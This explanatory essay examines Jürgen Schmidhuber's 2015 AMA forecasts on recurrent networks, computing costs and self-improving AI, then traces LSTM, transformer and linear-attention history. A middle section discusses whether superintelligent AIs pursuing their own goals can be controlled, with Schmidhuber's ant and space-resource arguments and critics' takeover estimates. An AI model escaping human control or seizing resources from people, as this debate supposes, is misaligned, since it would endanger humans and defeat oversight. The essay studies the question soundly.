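# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2015 Reddit forecasts for general and self-improving AI

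## What did Schmidhuber forecast in March 2015?

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks and self-improving programs since the late 1980s. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design that he and his students developed from the 1990s onwards. By 2015, Google, Microsoft and IBM had adopted it for speech and translation. On 4 March 2015 he opened an "Ask Me Anything" session (AMA) on Reddit's r/MachineLearning forum, and he answered questions there for several days. The most popular question was why his group did not publish the code behind its competition wins. Other users asked where machine learning would be in five, ten and twenty years, and whether machines much smarter than people would be a threat.

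Schmidhuber was then scientific director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. The introduction to the AMA said that since about the age of 15 he had wanted to build an optimal scientist through self-improving AI, and then retire. Six months before the AMA, he had co-founded a company, NNAISENSE, with much the same purpose. His biography in a March 2016 InfoQ interview, *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, gives the company's aim as "building the first practical general purpose AI".

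NNAISENSE ended up doing narrower work. According to the start-up directory startup.ch, it served industries including steel and glass production, robotics and renewable energy, and worked with an Audi subsidiary on learning to park. In October 2025 the Frankfurt fund manager ACATIS, its partner for more than ten years, bought the whole company. NNAISENSE now works exclusively for ACATIS, developing a "Large Investing Model" that generates scenarios for financial markets (ACATIS, 2025). Schmidhuber directs the AI Initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and keeps a post at IDSIA. Since September 2026 he has also been Chief Scientific Advisor to Sakana AI in Tokyo, with a role in its laboratory for recursive self-improvement (*The Next Frontier*, 2026).

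### The forecasts and their hedges

A neural network is a program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. Training changes these weights step by step to improve the network's outputs. Schmidhuber measured the size of networks in connections, which most researchers now call parameters. His forecasts mainly concern recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. General AI, or AGI, is AI that can learn and solve about as wide a range of problems as a person can. The systems of 2015 were nowhere near that. They recognised speech, captioned images or translated from English to French.

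The forecasts appear in *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection of answers that the machine-learning blog FastML found interesting and grouped by topic. Readers can't tell from it what Schmidhuber left unsaid, since it omits some answers, including at least one on risk that another blog quoted. The wording looks reliable, because a year later Schmidhuber referred InfoQ back to the AMA and repeated several sentences almost word for word.

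| Forecast | Horizon | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks in language processing, speech recognition and video analysis become trivial for large recurrent networks | "Soon", in reply to a question about the next five years or so | "Perhaps" |
| The largest recurrent networks grow from about a billion connections to a trillion at the same price | "Soon" | None |
| Hardware matches the brain's thousand trillion or so connections at an economic price | Another decade "or so" | "May" |
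| Recurrent networks that learn from rewards find their first serious uses in real robots | Possibly within five years | "Not so sure when" |
| Existing algorithms, or minor extensions of them, achieve many important superhuman feats | No date | None |
| Computers become more than 10,000 times faster at the same price | 2035 | Only if Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, holds |
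| Huge recurrent networks take in speech, text, video and other data at once and keep learning new skills | 2035 | "I expect", given that much computing power |
| Learning algorithms that improve the way they themselves learn become "the real big thing" | No date, though "starting to become a practical reality" | "I like to believe" |

Schmidhuber was most confident that recurrent networks would soon grow much larger, writing that it did not take a genius to predict this. He was more cautious about what the networks would do, and more cautious still about robots. His firmest date was 2035, when he said computers would offer roughly the power of a human brain in a small portable device. That forecast is about hardware speed and leaves open whether anyone will know how to make such a machine think. None of the answers in FastML's selection gives a date for general AI.

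He also made no forecast for 2025. When asked about the next five, ten and twenty years, he noted that 2025 would be the centenary of the first transistor patent, then skipped the ten-year question as too difficult. He called the twenty-year question even harder, but answered it with the hardware and giant networks in the table. He said he had "no idea what is going to happen" to civilisation as a result of the two combined, except that everything would change. He compared a person predicting the future of humankind to a single neuron predicting what its brain will do.

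This was more guarded than some of his earlier statements. *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011) contains his emailed answers to a questioner from LessWrong, a web forum much concerned with the dangers of AI. Asked how likely an AI at or below human level was to rewrite itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours or days, he replied "High for the next few decades", explaining that some of his group's work seemed to be almost there. In 2012 he wrote that an intelligence explosion would come within a few decades if trends continued.

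Readers on LessWrong noticed how closely the forecast followed Schmidhuber's own research. One of them, Daniel_Burfoot, called this "Schmidhubristic". Another, CarlShulman, described a survey at an AGI conference in which researchers' dates clustered within the next few decades, about the length of their own careers. He suspected that many of them assumed that if their own approach failed, nobody else's would succeed. A third commenter, Will_Newsome, doubted that this bias affected Schmidhuber much. The AMA gives some support to both views. Schmidhuber's "real big thing" was the subject of his 1987 diploma thesis, and four of the eight forecasts in the table are about recurrent networks, his laboratory's specialty. Yet he hedged his forecast of self-improving algorithms, the goal he cared about most, by saying that he liked to believe in them.

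### A few simple principles

Schmidhuber was so confident about scale because he thought most of the ideas already existed. He told the AMA that much of the coming progress would not be a scientific breakthrough, since many of the basic methods were already known. He pointed to 2011, when his team achieved the first superhuman result in a controlled visual classification contest using algorithms that were all at least two decades old. If that is the general pattern, then computing power is what limits progress, and its price is the best thing for a forecaster to track.

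He also holds the stronger view that general AI itself will turn out to be simple enough to write down in a few lines. FastML's selection does not include this view, but he defended it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, recorded in 2018. He argued by induction from two groups of programs. The first consists of methods that mathematicians have proved optimal, such as a universal problem solver that Marcus Hutter devised in Schmidhuber's laboratory around 2002. If some unknown method finds the shortest route through *n* cities in about *n*⁵ steps, Hutter's program will need about *n*⁵ + *c* steps, where *c* is the fixed number of steps needed to search for a proof that the method works. As *n* grows, *c* becomes negligible, so the program solves almost all large problems about as fast as anything can. It is only a few lines long. The practical programs in the second group are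 also short. Schmidhuber said that the most successful recurrent networks fit into five lines of pseudocode.

Schmidhuber conceded that *c* is far too large for any problem people want to solve. Manfred, a commenter on the 2011 exchange, had made the same point, noting that a brute-force search for the best program under a megabyte runs into numbers like two to the power of a million. The first group of programs is therefore general but useless in practice, while the second is useful but has no guarantee of generality and, by Schmidhuber's own account, very little theory. Neither group contains a short program that is both general and fast, so the existence of such a program remains to be shown. Schmidhuber believed that a theory of problem solving under limited resources would close the gap, and that it might need only "a few little tiny twists" to what was already known, but the two groups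 of programs do little to support that hope.

Fridman objected that five lines of pseudocode rest on layers of earlier abstraction. Schmidhuber agreed, citing matrix multiplication and calculus, and said that only the final step would be simple. The five lines also describe only how a network learns. What it has learned is stored in the weights of its connections, and the largest LSTM networks of 2015 had about a billion connections. A very short learning rule can therefore produce an enormous amount of learned detail, and its length does not indicate how much data or computing the learning will take.

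Other writers have treated this as an open question. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár ask how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics. They suggest that the answer could help narrow down forecasts of AI. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, takes up the same question. Its author has no serious doubt that an intelligent computer is possible but allows that it may be extremely complicated.

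### Control, and the comparison with ants

When asked in the AMA about the threat from superintelligence, Schmidhuber guessed that there is no lasting way to control systems that pursue their own goals and are much smarter than humans. He was still optimistic because he hoped those goals would seldom conflict with human ones, and he gave two reasons for this hope.

His first reason was that creatures take an interest in those they can compete or collaborate with. Politicians are interested in other politicians, scientists in other scientists and goats in other goats, so he expected very intelligent AIs to care mostly about one another. He added that people are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, apart from the few that invade their homes, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. His second reason was that robots could find far more resources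 in space. He argued that humans live in a thin film around one planet, full of oxygen that makes robots rust, and that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, while the asteroid belt holds material for any number of robot factories. He therefore asked why advanced robots should care about the Earth.

Schmidhuber repeated the ant comparison in a 2017 interview with the consultancy BCG. In the podcast, he spoke of a "protection through lack of interest", but added that AIs would first be fascinated by life and by their own origins until they had understood both.

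But ants are in more danger from people's building projects than from their hatred. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses ants to argue the opposite of what Schmidhuber does. When people want a suburb, they bulldoze the site, and the ant colony there dies because the builders are stronger and want something else. Schmidhuber's figure for the weight of all ants does not answer this objection. It shows that a large and varied family of insects has survived alongside people, but any one colony can still be destroyed. Humans are a single species, and they need farmland, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, while ants can live in the cracks of a pavement.

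The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that horses outlived their economic usefulness because some people like having them around. An AI that cared about humans in that way would spare them too, but the essay argues that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care. On this view, the danger is an AI's lack of interest in humans, and Schmidhuber's protection would begin to fail once his AIs had finished studying life and turned to other things.

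His argument from resources is better, and even some people who fear an AI takeover accept its numbers. A reply to that essay estimates that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. That gives an AI little motive to attack, and even a slight concern for people might be enough for it to leave them the Earth. The same reply nevertheless puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions nearer to 50 per cent than to 1 per cent, partly because an AI that develops as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat in the process. Its first factories, power stations and launch sites would stand on Earth, so sparing the planet would slow an AI down most at the start, when it had nowhere else to build, even though the asteroid belt may hold far more material.

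*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* supports Schmidhuber's view, arguing from the natural world that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals very often settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. It also claims that there is no reason to expect different odds between humans and AGI. This second claim is weaker because the essay's argument concerns agents that all have some power over each other, while Schmidhuber's comparison with ants assumes that humans would have almost no power over AGI.

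His own earlier writing also counts against the hope. In a paper quoted in the 2011 exchange, he wrote that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody posts a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give such systems many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and competition for physical resources will decide which goals spread. Such selection favours AIs that take whatever they can use, including Earth and its factories. The commenter loup-vaillant saw another tension. Schmidhuber seemed to expect both a very fast leap to superintelligence and a world of many competing AIs, although the first system to make the leap could be expected to take over before it had rivals. David Scott Krueger answered that this depends on how fast the leap is and what physical means the system has.

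In another AMA answer, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Schmidhuber called AI researcher Stuart Russell's concerns reasonable. He considered the Gödel machine a partial remedy. This is his theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change serves its initial goals. Its builders would have a chance to set it on the right path at the start. He added that others might build Gödel machines with different goals, and that the machines would compete.

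In 2011 the commenter jimrandomh agreed that provable friendliness looked doomed and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that nobody should publish the recipe. A questioner in the AMA quoted Schmidhuber's old passage and asked whether he still believed it and whether secrecy would be better. Schmidhuber guessed that the biggest threat to humans would, as always, come from other humans, because people share similar goals and so come into conflict. The answer that FastML printed does not say whether he would publish. If he is right about people, his argument that AIs will have little interest in humans covers only AIs that choose their own goals, not those that people use against each other.

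## Has computing become cheap enough for human-level AI?

The date 2035 rests on the rule of thumb that a fixed sum of money buys ten times as much computation every five years. In the AMA, Schmidhuber mentioned only Moore's law. He set out the five-year rule in a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, tracing it back to 1941, when the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed the first working program-controlled computer. Zuse's machine carried out roughly one operation a second. Fifteen tenfold gains over the next 75 years multiply to a million billion, which is how much cheaper Schmidhuber said computing had become.

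This growth rate is about 58 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. It gives a factor of 100 in a decade and 10,000 in twenty years, the figure in the AMA. Between March 2015 and December 2026 it gives a factor of about 220.

### What a dollar buys

The closest measurement, *Chip performance per dollar* by the research group Epoch AI, divides the combined peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Since 2023 this ratio has grown by about 49 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. Schmidhuber's 58 per cent lies within that range, but small differences compound. At 49 per cent, performance per dollar grows about 2,900-fold in twenty years and reaches the ten-thousandfold gain in 2038 instead of 2035. At 36 per cent, it reaches that gain around 2045.

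The three-year record is short and uneven. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives much the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times more. Under Schmidhuber's rule, it would buy about 63 times more after those nine years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a slightly slower rate than the Nvidia comparison, with the cost of a given level of performance falling by 30 per cent a year.

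Part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic. A chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits. Neural networks still work well with less precision, so chip designers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Epoch AI adjusts for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number.

Two graphics cards show how much the result depends on that choice. The GeForce GTX Titan X, which Nvidia launched at $999 two weeks after the AMA opened, performs nearly seven trillion 32-bit operations a second. The GeForce RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion, or about eight times as many per dollar. The rule calls for more than 90 times as many. With 4-bit numbers, the newer card performs about 1,700 trillion operations a second, which is about 125 times as many per dollar as the older card performs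 with 32-bit numbers.

So the rule fails badly on the first measure and holds on the second, but neither measure is quite fair. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit figures but notes that modern AI training typically uses faster, less precise calculations, so the first measure understates what AI developers get. The second wrongly treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. Chip designers also can't reduce precision many more times, because few bits remain to remove. According to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, chips have become about 36 per cent faster each year at a constant 16 bits, before accounting for price.

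Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought in late 2025. Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. The cost of making computing hardware may therefore have fallen faster than its market price.

### Rents rose in 2026

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, and rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their customers, plunged (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks these prices, said rents for three generations of Nvidia chips had risen 15 to 20 per cent since January, after falling the year before. The rise may not last, as The Information's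 *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

This fits poorly with one of Schmidhuber's own applications of the rule. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he said that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. At that rate, a chip loses more than a third of its value every year. Yet in Li's figures, the rent for the A100, an old chip by 2026, went up. The rule describes how much computation the newest machines offer for the money. Old machines can keep their value when demand exceeds the supply of new ones, and a single year of this is weak evidence about a trend over decades.

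### The price of a brain

Predicting when a portable device will have "human brain power" requires knowing how much computing a brain does. Nobody knows this, and estimates differ enormously. Schmidhuber wrote in Scientific American that all ten billion human brains together probably cannot perform more than 10³⁰ meaningful operations a second. That works out to at most 10²⁰ per brain, though the true figure could be far lower.

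Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) reviewed several methods of estimation. Estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, such as the number of synapses and how often signals cross them, mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and unlikely that it would take more than 10²¹.

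By Epoch AI's average, a dollar bought about 90 billion 16-bit operations per second at the end of 2025. The table applies that figure to each estimate, then projects it ten years ahead at 49 per cent growth a year. The figure assumes the chips run at their theoretical peak and includes only their cost, not that of the rest of the machine or its electricity.

| Operations a second in one brain | Cost in chips, end of 2025 | Cost in chips, end of 2035 |
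|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, the low end of the mechanistic estimates | About $110 | About $2 |
| 10¹⁵, probably enough according to Carlsmith | About $11,000 | About $210 |
| 10¹⁷, the high end of the mechanistic estimates | About $1.1 million | About $21,000 |
| 10²⁰, Schmidhuber's ceiling | About $1.1 billion | About $21 million |

At least on price, Schmidhuber's forecast for 2035 looks good if Carlsmith's middle figure is right, but it fails by a wide margin if the brain comes anywhere near Schmidhuber's own upper limit. Under his rule each factor of ten takes five years, so the top and bottom rows are 35 years of progress apart. His date therefore depends much more on how much computing the brain does than on whether computing improves by 49 or 58 per cent a year.

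"Portable" also requires low power use. Schmidhuber told the AMA that graphics chips used much more energy than brains, and they still do. The RTX 5090 reaches 10¹⁵ operations a second if 4-bit operations count, but it draws up to 575 watts, while a brain runs on about 20. Stanford HAI estimates that energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the gap would close about ten years after the card's launch, again in 2035.

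Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Storing the brain's thousand trillion or so connections at 4 bits each takes 500 terabytes. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so this would take more than 15,000 cards, which would cost about $31 million at the launch price. The largest models with published sizes have one or a few trillion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the brain has connections, though the leading laboratories don't publish the sizes of their best models.

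By Schmidhuber's own rule, matching the brain's connections would take longer than the decade or so he allowed. Going from the billion connections of the largest LSTM networks in 2015 to a thousand trillion is a millionfold increase, which would take 30 years at tenfold every five years, or until 2045. Even if he meant the decade to begin only once a trillion connections had become affordable, the remaining thousandfold increase would take 15 years.

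### The same rule, later dates

Over the next two years Schmidhuber gave several more dates. In March 2016 he told InfoQ that brain power would fit in a small device by 2036. He said in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that by 2041, LSTM networks with as many connections as a human cortex would cost no more than the much smaller networks in use when he spoke. He told Futurism at the World Government Summit in Dubai, no later than February 2017, that the singularity, the point at which machines become smarter than people, was "just 30 years away, if the trend doesn't break".

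| Source | What he expected | Growth needed | Time under the rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA, 2015 | Brain power in a small portable device | 10,000 times | 20 years | 2035 |
| InfoQ, 2016 | The same | 10,000 times | 20 years | 2036 |
| BCG, 2017 | Networks with as many connections as the cortex | 100,000 times | 25 years | 2041 |
| Futurism, by February 2017 | Cheap devices with as many connections as the brain, and the singularity | 1,000,000 times | 30 years | About 2047 |

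The last growth figure, the increase from a billion connections to a thousand trillion, is an inference because Futurism printed only the 30 years. It fits that period exactly.

His forecast moved back by a year between 2015 and 2016 because he started counting a year later. He had chosen a round factor, 10,000, and remarked that the result "sounds more or less like" a brain. The gap between 2036 and 2047 also reflects a switch from measuring processing speed to counting connections, and from the cortex to the whole brain. He told Futurism that a cheap device might match all human brains together in 50 years, but this doesn't follow from his rule. Under the rule, matching one brain takes 30 years and going from one brain to ten billion takes another 50, for a total of 80.

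### From a fast computer to a general intelligence

In Futurism, Schmidhuber argued directly from cheap hardware to the singularity. He was more careful in Scientific American, where he wrote that LSTM alone was "not sufficient for a true AI", because it learns from examples that a teacher supplies, whereas a general AI must find and solve problems in unfamiliar surroundings. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a learning method and something to learn from. Better hardware makes experiments with learning methods cheaper, but researchers still have to find out which method will work.

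Schmidhuber told InfoQ that within "not so many years" a neural network would learn to be as smart as a little animal, able to plan, reason and break a wide variety of problems into smaller ones. Human-level AI might then follow "a few years or decades later". His argument was that evolution took billions of years to produce smart animals but only a few million more to produce people. Since technology evolves much faster than life, he expected the step from animal-level to human-level AI to be short.

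The argument is partly convincing, because a few million years leaves little time for entirely new machinery to evolve, so human intelligence probably reuses most of what other apes have. But how long a step took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. The forecast is also loose, since Schmidhuber put no date on animal-level AI and "a few years or decades" could mean five years or fifty. AI has also not developed in the order he described. The networks that now write software and prove theorems learned largely from human text, without first learning to move around in the world as an animal does.

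### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

Schmidhuber's rule about hardware prices leaves out two things that have mattered more since 2015, one of which is better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with less than 1.6-fold for hardware under Schmidhuber's rule. Over five years, the rule gives a tenfold improvement, while sixfold annual progress would give a nearly 8,000-fold improvement if it lasted that long.

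Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. By that estimate, developers can already afford many times more computation for one model than a person uses in growing up and getting an education, though by Schmidhuber's ceiling they are still about a thousand times short.

 

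The improvement has lowered the prices that AI users pay. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms, better chips and competition between sellers all contributed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a more cautious figure, reporting that prices fell more than tenfold in the two years to March 2025. It also notes that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The capabilities of small machines have therefore improved much faster than Schmidhuber's rule implies.

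The other omission is growth in spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.4 times a year, so higher spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in training computation on a logarithmic scale. The largest training runs grew by a factor of roughly 10,000 in about six years, an increase Schmidhuber expected from falling prices over twenty years. Kaplan cautions that public estimates of training computation for Claude models have typically been too high, which may mean that the true growth was slower.

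Schmidhuber told BCG that even without further algorithmic breakthroughs, faster hardware would bring "lots of superhuman performance results". He was right that scale would matter a lot. But companies reached that scale early by paying for it, and they also had better algorithms. Hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

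### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters now argue mainly about how quickly AI can improve itself and take over human work, and much less about the price of chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than general AI. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

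The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil's median is within a year of the date Schmidhuber gave BCG, but the two were forecasting different things. Schmidhuber forecast that networks with as many connections as a cortex would become affordable in 2041, whatever they could do. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will outperform human experts more than a decade before he expected such networks to be affordable.

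## Did recurrent networks become the dominant design?

Schmidhuber expected recurrent networks to use this cheap computing. For about two years after the AMA he seemed to be right, as LSTM networks improved speech recognition and translation at Google. In 2017, a team of mostly Google researchers published the transformer, a design with no recurrence, and it soon displaced the LSTM in language processing. Recurrent layers have since returned in some of the largest models, but they differ from the LSTM in ways that matter for his forecast.

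### How an LSTM keeps information

A recurrent network updates its internal state at every step by a simple formula, which Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write as

*s*ₜ = σ(*W*ᴿ*s*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ᴵ*x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, a list of numbers that might stand for a word, and *s*ₜ is the network's internal state, another list of numbers. The matrices *W*ᴿ and *W*ᴵ hold the connection weights, and σ is a function such as tanh that maps each result into a fixed range. The same weights apply at every step, so the network can process a text of any length, and its state takes up the same amount of memory throughout.

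To train the network, the learning algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. It works backwards from the error, multiplying the error signal at each step by a factor that depends on the recurrent weights and the slope of σ. If that factor is typically 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the signal to about one part in 38,000, and the network learns almost nothing about how an early word affects a late one. A factor of 1.1 makes the signal nearly 14,000 times larger, but programmers can cap it. Sepp Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's first student, analysed the vanishing signal in his 1991 diploma thesis. Schmidhuber told InfoQ that standard recurrent networks failed when the events they had to connect were only ten steps apart.

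The LSTM adds a memory cell, *c*ₜ, and three gates:

*c*ₜ = *r*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *z*ₜ

*s*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Each gate holds values between 0 and 1. Gate *r* sets how much of the old content stays in the cell, *i* sets how much of the new content *z* enters, and *o* sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. The network computes all three from the current input and its own previous state, so it can learn when to store or drop something. While *r* stays close to 1, the content passes from step to step almost unchanged, and so does the error signal on its way back. In an October 2026 keynote published by Sakana AI (2026), Schmidhuber described the core of the LSTM as a unit connected to itself with a weight of 1.0, which leaves a value unchanged even after thousands of steps.

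### The "ultimate" networks

When a user asked in the AMA why he thought recurrent networks were "the ultimate NNs", Schmidhuber replied that they are general computers, like a laptop. According to his answer in FastML, a recurrent network's weight matrix is its program, which can contain loops and recursion. A feedforward network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, so it can't keep repeating an operation until a job is done. He regarded feedforward networks as a special case of recurrent ones. He also expected physics to push hardware in the same direction, towards many processors joined by many short wires and a few long ones.

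The weakness of this argument is that a network may be able to run a program that training will never find. The networks that failed at ten steps were also general computers in his sense. The LSTM, his best-known invention, succeeded because it was easier to train, which is evidence that generality isn't enough. A rival design could become dominant by learning faster on the available chips, even if it were less general.

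### Speech and translation at Google

Early results supported the forecast. *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice* (Danko, 2015) announced in July 2015 that an LSTM had cut errors in Google's voicemail transcripts by 49 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the LSTM's advantage. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) explained that the old system still used a statistical method from before the neural-network era, and that Google also retrained the new one on voicemails donated by users.

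Progress was slower where LSTMs were already in use. *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) reports tests on voice searches with added background noise. For LSTMs that process sound only forwards, as a live service needs, a new training method lowered the word error rate from 14.0 to 12.9 per cent.

Translation came next. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a translator with eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation. The team reported about 60 per cent fewer errors than Google's existing phrase-based system, measuring error as the gap between machine and human translations when bilingual raters scored both from 0 to 6. For English into Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the LSTM 5.428 and human translators 5.504,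 so the LSTM closed 87 per cent of the gap. For English into Chinese it closed 58 per cent. Each test used 500 isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and the team left longer and harder texts for later. But for simple sentences in some languages, machine translation had come close to human quality 18 months after Schmidhuber wrote that many language tasks would "perhaps soon become trivial".

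### What the transformer changed

An LSTM has to finish step 99 before it can begin step 100, even in training, when the whole text is available from the start. This wastes the main strength of graphics chips, which is doing many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed this bottleneck by eliminating recurrence.

Their transformer computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. To process a word in the text it is writing, the network compares that word's query with the keys of the word itself and all earlier words. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the output of this operation, called attention, is the weighted average of the values. During training, the network doesn't need to finish one word before starting the next, so it can process a whole text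 in parallel. Attention also connects any two words directly, whereas in a recurrent network information about the first must be carried through every step in between. Google's LSTM translator already used attention to link its reading and writing halves, but Vaswani and colleagues showed that a translator could do without the LSTM.

They measured quality by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. From English to German, their large transformer scored 28.4, and a combination of eight of Google's LSTM translators scored 26.3. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about one fifty-fifth of the computation used to train the LSTMs. From English to French, the smaller transformer did worse than a single LSTM translator, but the large one beat the combination of eight, 41.8 to 41.2, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

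Direct connections require a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of *n* words, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, Vaswani and colleagues give the computation in an attention layer as proportional to *n*²*d* and that in a recurrent layer as proportional to *nd*². If *d* is 1,000, an attention layer needs about a twentieth as much computation as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 words, but 100 times as much for a text of 100,000. Schmidhuber said in his keynote that a text 1,000 times longer needs a million times the computation, and gave this as one reason for the enormous investment in data centres. His figure is right for attention, but the transformer's other layers process each word separately, so their computation grows only a thousandfold.

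### Recurrence returns

Schmidhuber also told the Tokyo audience that he had published the first variant of the transformer himself, in 1991, under the name Fast Weight Controller. The claim rests on a short piece of algebra that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out. Put all the keys into a matrix *K* and all the values into a matrix *V*. Without the softmax, the output for a query *q* is *V*(*K*ᵀ*q*), and moving the brackets gives (*VK*ᵀ)*q*. The product *VK*ᵀ is a matrix *W* whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text, and each new word simply adds a term to it:

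*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ ⊗ *k*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *W*ₜ*q*ₜ

The symbol ⊗ stands for a table of every number in one list multiplied by every number in the other. The update is recurrent, and its state is a matrix. In Schmidhuber's 1991 system, one network learned to change the "fast" weights of another by adding products of this kind. This is equivalent to what researchers now call linear attention, except for normalisation, the step that makes the attention weights add up to one. Schmidhuber has a stake in this result, but anyone can check the algebra, and a different group had already derived the recurrent form of linear attention in 2020.

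Removing the softmax has a cost, however, and Irie and Gershman report that the basic linear transformer performs far worse than the ordinary one. Schlag and colleagues trace part of the problem to limited storage. If each key has *d* numbers, at most *d* keys can be fully distinct from one another, and beyond that the network retrieves mixtures of several values. Their remedy is to look up the value already stored under a key and write only the difference:

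*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ(*v*ₜ − *W*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ) ⊗ *k*ₜ

The network computes βₜ, the strength of the correction, at every step. Later designs, such as Gated DeltaNet (2025), combine this rule with a decay factor that fades old content, much as the LSTM's gate *r* does. The xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM, includes a version with a matrix memory and a similar decay.

| Design | What it keeps from earlier text | Cost of reading *n* words | Parallel training |
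|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Lists of fixed size | Grows with *n* | No |
| Transformer | A key and a value for every word | Attention grows with *n*² | Yes |
| Linear attention | A matrix of fixed size | Grows with *n* | Yes |

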